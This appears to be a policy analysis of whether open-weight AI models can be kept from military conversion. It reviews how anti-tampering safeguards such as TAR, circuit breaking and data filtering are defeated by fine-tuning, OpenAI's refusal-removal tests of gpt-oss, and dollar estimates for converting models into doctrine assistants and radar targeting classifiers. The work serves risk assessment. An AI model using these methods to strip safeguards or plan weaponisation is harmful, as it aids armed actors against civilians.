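Ideally, a developer would release a model that stays good at civilian tasks and that nobody can fine-tune for military ones. *SOPHON* (2024) aimed to preserve a model's performance in its original domain while preventing fine-tuning from transferring it to a restricted one. The Ben-David bound limits how far this can succeed when the two domains are close. The argument below is inferred from that bound, not from experiments on any safeguard.

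Take a civilian task C and a military task M with the same labels. For instance, C might be deciding whether a frame of film from a delivery company's drone contains a truck, and M the same decision for film from an army's drone with the same camera. Treating C as the source domain and M as the target, the bound states that for any classifier in the class,

error on M ≤ error on C + ½ × domain divergence + λ

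Rearranging gives

error on C ≥ error on M − ½ × domain divergence − λ

Suppose half the divergence is 0.05, λ is 0.03, and the developer wants the model to be wrong on M at least 40% of the time. Then its error on C must be at least 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.32, or 32%. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the model would be of little use to the delivery company.

The inequality holds for the released model and every version anyone could fine-tune from it, provided they all belong to the same class. If a civilian customer reduces the error on C to 5%, that version's error on M is at most 13%, even if the customer has never seen military film. A safeguard that prevented everyone from getting below 40% error on M would also prevent everyone from getting below 32% error on C.

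If a developer adds a filter that declines to label military film, it may also block civilian film, because a small divergence means that classifiers of this kind can hardly tell the two apart. If the filter is one of the classifiers that the divergence covers, it can refuse military film at most 5 percentage points more often than civilian film. Blocking 40% of the army's frames would then mean blocking at least 35% of the delivery company's.

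The argument holds only if both tasks have yes-or-no answers and the errors are averages over all the film in each domain, not over a small test set. The divergence must also be the true value for the class of classifiers, but the usual estimate tends to be too low. If half the divergence were really 0.15, the forced error on C would be 0.22, not 0.32. λ must also be small, which nobody can confirm without labelled military film.

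The constraint also weakens quickly as the tasks move apart. The next table keeps the error on M at 0.40 and λ at 0.03.

| Half the divergence | Lowest possible error on C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.37 or more | 0 |

In the earlier example of photographs and radar images, half the divergence was about 0.98, so the inequality allows a model that is perfect on photographs and useless on radar. It doesn't show that anyone can build such a model, let alone that it would stay useless on radar after fine-tuning. Labeling differences between the two tasks also reduce the error that the inequality forces on C. In the earlier truck example, where civilian trucks count for C but not for M, λ is at least 0.30, so the forced error on C is at most 0.10.

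The formula doesn't apply to a language model that writes its answers, but the medical experiment shows a similar pattern. After filtering and suppression, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was 4.09 worse than the unfiltered one on their measure of medical question-answering. It was 0.59 worse on biology, the nearest subject, and 0.16 worse on general subjects. A developer who wanted to suppress military logistics should expect some damage to civilian logistics and little damage to unrelated subjects such as poetry.

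Conversion is easiest when the military task is nearly the same as the civilian one, but a safeguard that prevented it would also make the model worse for civilian users. Safeguards are therefore most likely to be practical when the military task is far from anything civilians need, and those tasks tend to require the most new data anyway.

### What a credible claim has to report

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes testing under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem, and *TamperBench* criticizes studies for differing in their attacks, assumptions and measures. Until there is an agreed test, an assessor can ask a developer for four kinds of evidence.

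A **cost curve** plots what the attacker has gained against the amount of fine-tuning, up to a budget that the attacker could afford. Showing that a safeguard resists fine-tuning at a single budget isn't enough. Zloczower and colleagues repeat a rule from earlier research on attacks, that evaluators should check that doubling the number of steps doesn't help, because few attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. For a state military, the curve should extend at least to the cost of a project like SALUTE, and preferably to the tens of thousands of dollars that a team might spend finding its own method.

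The curve should also reflect the attacker's best choice of settings. In a February 2026 comparison of earlier defences, Rosati and colleagues used five training intensities to attack a model protected by TAR. At the two highest, the model's score on the biology test passed 60% after about 66 steps. At the lowest, it was only 31% after 510 steps, so testing that setting alone would have made the model look strongly resistant. The filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest intensity, which is another reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

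An **undefended comparison** applies the same attack to the same model without the safeguard. The gap between the two curves shows how much work the safeguard adds to the conversion. In the February comparison, the undefended model needed about 10 steps at the highest intensity, so TAR multiplied the work by six or seven. Part of that gap arose because the undefended model started at 48% and the protected one at 29%. Even if the whole gap is credited to TAR, it amounts to a few dozen steps. The assessor should then compare the gap with the effort of switching models, because a user who finds one model too hard to convert can download another that complies more readily, such as DeepSeek R1.

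A **test of retained usefulness** shows whether the attacker ends up with a useful model, so it has to cover the skills the military user needs. Zloczower and colleagues used 600 general questions, which would be a weak test for someone who wants a doctrine assistant. They had also used those questions to choose the settings of some defences. The developer should run the same tests on the safeguarded model before any attack, along with tests of the civilian tasks closest to the military one. VAA kept harmfulness low on Zephyr, but that result is much less attractive because the model had already lost ability before anyone attacked it.

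The developer also needs to show that the safeguard **resists training on data that look harmless**. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. As expected, the filtered models learned nothing about the subject removed from their training data. But circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous topics, quickly stopped working, so an attacker could have defeated it without collecting any dangerous material.

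This test matters especially for military work because most of the training data would look harmless. A manual on vehicle maintenance or field hygiene contains little that a developer would have included among its harmful examples, so a defence that blocks learning only from material resembling those examples may not block any of it. Refusals can also survive military fine-tuning, as they did almost intact in EdgeRunner 20B after training on 1.6 million military records. A developer can test its own model by fine-tuning it on a few million tokens of public manuals, then measuring how much doctrine it has learned and how often it still refuses.

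## Fine-tuning a model for the worst case before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can fine-tune the model towards harm under controlled conditions and measure how capable an attacker could make it. Testing only the released version understates this capability because the model may refuse questions it could answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

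A released model may also lack a skill that fine-tuning could add, as it did for DINOv2 with radar images. The problem may get worse as models grow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

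### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models, in two ways that an attacker might. They trained it to stop refusing requests, which had little effect on its general ability. They also trained it to improve its skill in dangerous subjects, with one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

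The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and the ability to collect specialised data, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At the $5 per GPU-hour assumed for SALUTE, a million dollars buys 200,000 GPU-hours, about 1,200 times what SALUTE's training took. The researchers also used OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods, which few attackers could match.

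OpenAI's researchers compared the fine-tuned model with three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which an attacker could already download. They also compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, to represent what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its risk framework at which a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm.

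On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable open-weight model on OpenAI's own tests, but it led clearly on only one. Most of its improvement came from web browsing and from removing refusals.

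Fine-tuning for cybersecurity achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Removing refusals couldn't help because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The researchers attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Fine-tuning for military planning could have the same problem, because training on more doctrine wouldn't help a model that loses track of a long task.

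OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but wouldn't significantly advance it. This finding contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

### Why halving the biology data made little difference

OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. To find out whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

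This is consistent with the strong effect of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed every matching document. Cutting a dataset in half probably keeps most of the important facts, since many appear in more than one document. The two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways that affect their biology scores, so the comparison could have missed a small effect.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little by quickly adding biology data back, but they also list restoring the filtered documents among the methods that could have raised their scores further. Leaving that step out of a military test would be a serious omission, because continued pretraining on military documents was cheap and effective for SALUTE's developers.

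### How much a score below o3 proves

Success in a worst-case test is stronger evidence than failure. If the fine-tuned model reaches a stated standard, conversion costs no more than the developer spent on data, labour and computing. If it falls short, someone with better data or a better method might still reach the standard, perhaps for less. OpenAI's failures are more informative than most because it is skilled at training, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their supporting software was simple.

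The open-weight rivals did not receive the same fine-tuning, which affects the estimate of how much the release added:

measured lead = new model after fine-tuning − rival as released

true lead = new model after fine-tuning − rival after the same fine-tuning

Suppose the new model scores 60 after fine-tuning, and a rival scores 55 as released but would reach 59 with the same training (invented figures). The measured lead is 5 points, but the true lead is 1. If fine-tuning wouldn't have made the rival worse, the measured lead is at least as large as the true one. Leaving the rival without fine-tuning therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little, although it could lead a more cautious developer to withhold a model unnecessarily.

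On the other hand, the capped budget may have led the study to underestimate the risk, because a richer attacker might have achieved more. METR (2025), an evaluation organisation that reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights, which was outside the study's scope. Tse and colleagues similarly note that a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for anyone to download. A small armed group might therefore obtain for free a model that cost someone else millions to convert.

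The comparison with o3 also left little margin for error. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High for biology. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders couldn't tell how far below the limit gpt-oss was.

By late 2026, o3 was also out of date as a point of comparison. Amazon (2026) reports that its open-weight model Ergo solved 65.4% of a held-out set of software tasks, compared with 58.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, and 55.3% for GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model newer than o3. These scores don't measure ability in biology or military work, but they suggest that the best open-weight models now beat o3 on many tasks without fine-tuning. A developer who finds that its new model beats o3 still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, or whether it adds anything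 to what people can do with models they can already download.

The limit that OpenAI measured for gpt-oss may also have risen, because an attacker can now train the same weights on answers from much stronger models. The 2025 result is therefore an estimate of what was possible with the methods and data of that time.

### Developers that used the method in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used part of the method before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The fine-tuned versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls them "refusal-suppressed variants", meant to estimate abilities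 the models already had. Neither document describes training to add skill in a dangerous subject, so the tests do not show how much an attacker with specialised data could add.

Meta announced the release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), which mentions extra safety training and states that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. The announcement does not describe fine-tuning the model to be harmful, though it refers readers to a model card and promises a fuller report. Meta may have run such a test without mentioning it there.

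In an earlier safety report, Meta assessed the first Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities as likely to reach "high risk" before safeguards. That version was mainly an in-house tool when it appeared in April, according to Fortune (2026). The open release is a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes software support for fine-tuning it further. The two versions may differ in capability, but given the earlier assessment, an assessor should still ask what the open one can do without safeguards. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed partly for security reasons.

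In their guide, Tse and colleagues recommend treating worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before any frontier open-weight release. Z.AI, which co-wrote the guide, released its own GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. It is unclear from the guide's account of that release whether the evaluations included fine-tuning the model to be harmful.

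### Why the gpt-oss study had no military test

OpenAI chose what to test from its Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the framework's High level and a little more training was unlikely to change that. The framework has no separate category for conventional military work, so the study did not test recognising vehicles, answering doctrine questions or planning operations.

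Other developers have also left out conventional military tasks. Thinking Machines' tests of dual-use abilities covered unconventional weapons and cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues set limits for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI.

One likely reason is that the harm from military skill depends on who uses it. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for help making a biological weapon, but soldiers, contractors and historians have good reasons to ask about doctrine, and OpenAI itself supplies the Pentagon. A military test would have to measure how much it costs to convert a model, and the risk of misuse by particular users would have to be judged separately.

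### Harmless tasks that can stand in for military ones

Most of the biology tests in the gpt-oss study were stand-in tasks, which are harmless tasks that require much the same skills as the harmful ones. They included finding errors in ordinary laboratory procedures, a skill that would also help someone making a weapon.

For military vehicle recognition, a developer could use radar images of civilian vehicles, as the Air Force Research Laboratory did. The model would still have to adapt from photographs to radar, learn from few labels and tell similar vehicles apart. A stolen copy would identify civilian cars and trucks, though it could still shorten the work of making a military version. For doctrine questions, the developer could use the manuals of a civilian emergency service, and for planning, a simulated disaster relief operation with late and contradictory reports.

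The developer would need to check that the stand-in predicts how many labels the military task requires. It could compare the results of several older public models on civilian vehicles with their published results on MSTAR, the collection with ten military vehicles. If the models that need the fewest labels for civilian vehicles also need the fewest for MSTAR, the stand-in is probably a good guide. If the rankings differ, a low score on the stand-in would be poor evidence that a release is safe.

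A stand-in test that uses civilian vehicles would underestimate how much a careful military user has to spend to make the model dependable, because civilian drivers don't usually camouflage their cars. It also can't measure refusals, because a model has no reason to refuse a question about a delivery van. Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals on only one of their biology tests, the one with questions about making biological threats. A developer should therefore measure refusals of military requests separately, with questions like those that US Army veterans wrote for EdgeRunner AI's study.

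### Held-out conditions and several budgets

A fine-tuned model can score well by memorising the test. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, experts wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. For the cybersecurity tests, the researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final score and blocked websites that contained solutions.

A military version of this test should hold back entire conditions from training, such as all the images from one scene or viewing angle. Shaya's tests showed that holding back random images from familiar scenes isn't enough. The developer should report scores for both familiar and new conditions, since some users need the model to work only in familiar ones.

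The test also needs several budgets because users can spend very different amounts. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of user, and the table adds an illustrative computing budget in dollars for each.

| User | What they can do | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Run the model as released, or a version someone else has altered | $0 |
| Skilled developer | Fine-tune it on one machine | $1,000 |
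| Professional team | Fine-tune all its weights and build software around it | $50,000 |
| Well-resourced actor | Retrain it with private data and resources like the developer's | $1 million or more |

The lowest budget at which the model meets the standard is an upper limit on the computing cost of the conversion. If a model fails with $1,000 and succeeds with $50,000, the user needs at most $50,000 of computing, and further tests between those amounts could narrow the estimate. The developer may not need a separate training run for each amount. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) presents a framework that measures a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning as well as before and after. Results from partway through a long run can give a first estimate for smaller budgets, although the best settings for a short run may differ.

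For images, the budget has to include labels. If one person can label 1,500 images a month at a cost of $10,000, the 10,000 labels that DINOv2 needed to pass 80% on radar images would cost about $67,000. With only a few hundred labels, even a million dollars of extra computing might not have helped much. A developer who copied OpenAI's budget but used few labels could wrongly conclude that the conversion is hard.

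The strongest open-weight rival should get the same training, on at least one of the budgets. Wallace and colleagues didn't have the capacity to train every rival this way, but training one would show how much of the new model's measured lead remains when both have had the same training.

### The evaluator and what to publish

A developer that wants to release a model has an interest in finding it safe, so it might stop improving the fine-tuned version too early. An outside reviewer can help. METR made 17 recommendations when it reviewed the gpt-oss study, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. The changes included training data better matched to one of the biology tests and extra checks on that test's results.

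In its review, METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. A nondisclosure agreement let OpenAI review and approve METR's published account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR states that its conclusions didn't change.

For a military test, the evaluator should have access to the weights, choose the held-out conditions and record the pass mark before seeing any results. It should also be free to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval. A defence laboratory would have the expertise and the real data, but it might want to use the converted model itself. A civilian evaluator advised by former officers would have less of a conflict of interest.

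The developer and the evaluator should agree before the test on what to publish. Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in general terms and did not release the fine-tuned weights. A military test could follow the same approach, publishing the budgets, the number of labels, the pass mark and the overall scores with their margins of error, but withholding the fine-tuned weights, the training data and the exact settings. The evaluator would still need to see everything withheld. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't know whether a low score reflected a safe model or a weak attempt to convert it.

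Even overall scores could help a hostile user choose the cheapest model to convert. If the results differ greatly between models, the developer could publish cost ranges instead of exact figures and give the details only to the evaluator and the relevant authorities. It should still publish results that count against release, because publishing only reassuring ones would make every published result less credible.

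## Combining the estimates and deciding on release

Suppose three users want to convert an open-weight model. The first wants an assistant that answers questions about military doctrine. The second wants to recognise vehicles in radar images taken in familiar conditions, and the third wants to recognise the same vehicles in new scenes as well. None has an archive of images, and all pay $10,000 per person-month and $5 per GPU-hour (both assumed). Here, measured figures are those that published projects report, derived figures come from arithmetic on other figures, and assumed figures are guesses.

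### Three worked estimates

The doctrine assistant copies SALUTE, the South Korean project. SALUTE's documents were free, and its training took 166 GPU-hours (measured), which costs $830 (derived). Writing the training questions should add about $1,700 (derived), because the French defence project used about twice as much energy to write its largest set of questions as to train on them. One engineer works for one month (assumed). The base model has had no refusal training, so there should be none to remove. For testing, officers vet 5,626 questions, the same number that officers vetted for EdgeRunner AI (measured), at two minutes each (assumed), which costs about $12,000 (derived).

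The second user wants to identify 40 types of vehicle with about 83% accuracy. DINOv2 reached that with 10,000 labelled images (measured). The team that produced those images spent roughly 48 person-months collecting 97,375 images and 64 labelling them, if everyone worked full time (derived). Each image therefore costs about $11.50, including nearly $5 for collection. This excludes the aircraft and the radar, which could easily cost more than everything else. The user also needs about 2,000 images for testing (assumed).

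The third user wants the same accuracy in five more kinds of scene. DINOv2's 10,000 images came from five scenes, or about 2,000 per scene if the images were evenly spread. Each new scene might need 2,000 images, or as many as 10,000 if nothing the model learned elsewhere helps. Both figures are assumptions. Testing takes 2,000 more images.

| Item | Doctrine assistant | Vehicles, familiar conditions | Vehicles, five more scenes |
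|---|---|---|---|
| Data | $1,700 (derived) | $115,000 (derived) | $230,000–690,000 (derived) |
| Computing | $830 (derived) | $100 (assumed) | $500 (assumed) |
| Engineer | $10,000 (assumed) | $10,000 (assumed) | $30,000 (assumed) |
| Safeguards | $0 (assumed) | $0 (derived) | $0 (derived) |
| Testing | $12,000 (derived) | $23,000 (derived) | $46,000 (derived) |
| Total | $25,000 (derived) | $150,000 (derived) | $310,000–770,000 (derived) |

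The zeros for safeguards in the vehicle columns follow from the kind of model, since an image classifier cannot refuse.

The third total covers the cost of ten known scenes, and the model could still fail in a new one. The best published score in scenes a network hadn't trained on is 33.6%, and nobody has shown how many images would raise it to 83%. If the user can't know in advance where the fighting will be, the assessor should record the cost as unknown.

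### Which assumption moves each total most

The estimate for the doctrine assistant depends heavily on the assumption that the team can copy a published method. A team that had to find its own might need 40 training runs, costing $33,000 in total, and two people for six months, costing $120,000. With other expenses, the total would be about $170,000, nearly seven times as much. Several teams have already published their methods, so the lower figure is more realistic for anybody starting now.

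For vehicles in familiar conditions, the required accuracy matters most. The next table changes only the number of training images.

| Accuracy (measured) | Training images (measured) | Total cost (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 4,000 | $80,000 |
| 83% | 10,000 | $150,000 |
| 92% | 20,000 | $260,000 |
| 99% | 68,091 | $820,000 |

If collectors and labellers earned $2,000 a month instead of $10,000, the 83% model would cost about $38,000. A state that already had the right images in its archives would save about $59,000 at the original wages, provided it could still identify the vehicles in them.

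The third total depends most on whether simulated images can replace real ones. Networks trained only on simulated images have recognised ten real vehicles about 87% of the time, though nobody has tried this in cluttered scenes. If it worked there, the total including the five extra scenes would be only about $190,000.

Computing is a small part of the cost in all three cases. Even including the writing of questions, it accounts for about a tenth of the doctrine assistant's cost and less than a thousandth of the cost of recognising vehicles in familiar conditions. Doubling the price of computing would add $2,500 to the first total and $100 to the second. A careless user would save more than that by skipping testing, and would pay about $12,500 for the assistant or $125,000 for the vehicle model.

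### What each form of release adds to the cost

These totals are a user's full costs, and a new release may save only a small part of them. Anyone can already download Qwen3 and build the doctrine assistant on it. DINOv2 is also public, so a new vision model would save the second user $11.50 for each labelled image it made unnecessary. If it needed 5,000 images instead of 10,000, it would save $57,500.

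That saving is also the most a developer can deny the user by withholding the model, because the user can always turn to the next best alternative. If the new model saves nothing, the choice between the release options below makes no difference to a hostile user, though it may matter a good deal to everyone else.

| Option | State that ignores the terms | Armed group | Law-abiding contractor | Civilian users |
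|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full open release | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Delayed release | A wait | A wait | A wait | A wait |
| Protected weights | Often under $100 | The same, plus finding someone with the skill | Some lost ability | Some lost ability |
| Access through a service | Up to the whole saving | Fees and the risk of losing the account | Fees, and trouble with secret data | Fees and less control |
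| Licence terms | Nothing | Nothing | The price of switching models | Some legal checking |

**Delayed release** postpones the saving until the developer publishes the weights or a rival publishes something as good. Open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by less than a year, so the second year of a two-year delay would probably achieve little. Even a few months could matter during a war, though. Delay also lets the developer learn from how people misuse the service while it can still cancel the release.

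**Protected weights** are published with safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. In most published tests, these safeguards added no more than a few hours of computing to the work of repurposing a model. Filtering military doctrine out of the training data would add about $20, which is what SALUTE's training on military documents cost. In the two vehicle cases, the published weights may contain no military skill to protect, since that skill comes from the user's own images.

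**Access through a service** is the only option that can remove the whole saving, mainly for users who have secret data or cannot hide who they are. It is less effective against users who can train a smaller model on the service's answers, as Chinese army researchers did with GPT-3.5's summaries of code. If the service accepted photographs but did not offer fine-tuning on radar images, the second user would go back to DINOv2.

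A contractor who obeys the licence terms has to pay to move to another model, and civilian users have to do some legal checking, but the terms don't hinder anyone who ignores them. *Beyond the Binary* argues against treating release as a choice between open and closed, and developers can combine the options. Meta, for instance, published Muse Spark 1.2 and kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed.

### What civilian users lose when a developer keeps the weights

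The best evidence comes from Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles's *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They read 258 papers whose researchers used an open model in a way that required its weights, and 137 whose researchers used closed models, and sorted the work into eight kinds of use. Five are possible only with the weights, including continued pretraining, compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, and combining models. Two others, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly require the weights. The eighth, prompting, works equally well through a service, and researchers with closed models did almost nothing else.

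Even when a service supports a researcher's experiments, nobody can repeat them after the developer retires the version they used. Miller and colleagues add that most of the open models in their sample can run on one GPU or a small cluster, which suits universities with little money.

The study counts uses but doesn't measure their value, so it can't show how much research would have stopped without open weights. Some researchers would have used an older open model instead. Miller and colleagues also looked only at published papers, which leaves out hospitals and companies that fine-tune models on confidential records. Chinese organisations contributed to 38% of the papers and American ones to 64%, so a developer that withheld weights to slow a rival state would also slow its own country's researchers.

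The features that make a model cheap to convert to military use are often the ones civilian users want. A vision model that saves an army 5,000 radar labels would probably save a similar number for people who map floods or sea ice. If 1,000 civilian teams (an invented number) each saved 5,000 labels, they would save about $33 million in labelling. A developer can't simply weigh that sum against deaths in a war, but it should know roughly how much restricting the model would cost civilian users.

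### The argument that commercial models spread targeting

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the debate over AI and weapons has concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and has neglected what armies already use AI for, which is intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). They also reject rules triggered by the amount of computing used in pretraining, since a small model tuned for one military purpose can serve it better than a large general one. Evidence since 2024 supports both points. Developers' pre-release tests still leave out conventional military tasks, and computing is the smallest expense in all three estimates above.

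Khlaaf and colleagues worry most about personal data. Commercial models learn from text and images about real people, which the researchers fear will link data collected for advertising to lists of targets. They point to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems the Israeli army has used in Gaza, all of which rely on personal data. They acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT). The three systems are therefore evidence of how much harm error-prone targeting can do, but not that commercial models spread such targeting.

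Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to remove personal data from training. That would prevent a model from revealing what it had memorised about someone, but a hostile user can supply the data. When Anthropic tested how well models could work out where Twitter users lived, it gave them a week of each person's posts, so a model that had never seen personal data in training might have done as well. Khlaaf and colleagues also propose restricting the flow of personal data itself, which would do more to keep it from hostile users.

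They also call discussion of whether to publish weights "futile", because attackers can extract training data and parameters from a closed model through its answers. This overstates the risk. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the papers they cite, recovers only part of a model, which is much less useful than a complete model that runs. Training a copy on a closed model's answers works for narrow tasks but generally produces a weaker model. Keeping the weights closed therefore makes repurposing somewhat more expensive, though by less than developers might believe.

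Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armies may need models built without commercial sources, so that someone can trace every input, though they accept that such a model would still make mistakes and could leak its data. Many states could afford the computing. Pretraining LLaMA-13B took 135,000 GPU-hours, or about $675,000 at the price assumed here. Finding a trillion tokens of traceable text would be much harder. A separate model would protect the army that built it from tampering, but it wouldn't stop an opponent from converting a public one.

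### The arguments for local models and open research

Defence users often want a model that they can run on their own machines and adapt. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises a WIRED article in which the American military and its contractors saw OpenAI's open-weight models as a way to get secure, offline and customisable systems. A ministry can also meet this need by buying a private copy of the weights under contract, without a public release. Small allies and start-ups have less bargaining power, so they would lose more than the Pentagon if public releases stopped.

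People in the armed forces also disagree about whether commercial models are good enough. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned of the models' "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. Controlling a model locally doesn't remove weaknesses already in its weights.

Defenders of openness rely partly on its benefits to research, for which Miller and colleagues provide fairly strong evidence. They also argue that equivalent models are already public, so withholding one more changes nothing. A September 2026 article in Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning Washington against broad restrictions on open models. An August commentary in Just Security argues that ending US open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push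 the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

The claim of equivalence is sometimes true, and an assessor can test it. It holds for doctrine questions, which small public models already answer well. It would have been false for drone guidance software in Anthropic's simulations, where the closed Opus 5 did far better than the open Kimi K3. A developer also can't use the claim to justify the first release of a new ability. Every later developer can point to that release, so the first developer carries most of the responsibility.

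If Chinese models replace American ones, as predicted, that would affect trade and influence over standards, but someone who converts a model to find targets does the same harm whichever country supplied the weights.

Another article in Just Security makes a more practical objection to export controls on open models, which is that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the weights. This would end open access and still do little about domestic misuse. That is a good argument against using export law for this purpose, but it doesn't settle whether developers should have to test a model before they publish it. In August 2026, a commentary in Tech Policy Press called banning open models "a terrible idea" but argued that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

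### The rules in late 2026

American policy has leaned towards openness since July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report assessed how much risk a release adds to the risks that already exist, and advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them for the time being. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to publish weights.

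The most important recent document is the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026). It directs the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

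*AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that two days later the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, expressed concern about "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos and said that companies had a responsibility to be careful with models that people could turn into weapons. Neither the order's test nor Michael's reported remarks cover vehicle recognition or doctrine, so a model that made radar targeting much cheaper could pass through the review unnoticed.

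An open-weight model might not be reviewed at all. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the guidelines exempted open-weight models from American companies. The exemption is hard to confirm because the administration still hadn't published the framework on 13 October. That day, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

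Export controls have changed even more. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open ones.

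The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found a year later that the rule was still in the federal regulations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights. BIS's press release (2026) describes the new rule's purpose as controlling remote access to advanced chips and doesn't mention weights.

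Published weights probably fall outside export law anyway. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, current to August 2026, excludes unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restriction, for example by posting it on the internet. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, but not for AI weights. The exception for gun files shows that regulators can keep control of a particular kind of dangerous file even after publication.

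Closed models can face tighter control. Commerce's June 2026 letter, which led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, treated access through a service as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel, because the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreign person. An Anthropic customer sued, but a court may never rule on whether the letter was lawful, because Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

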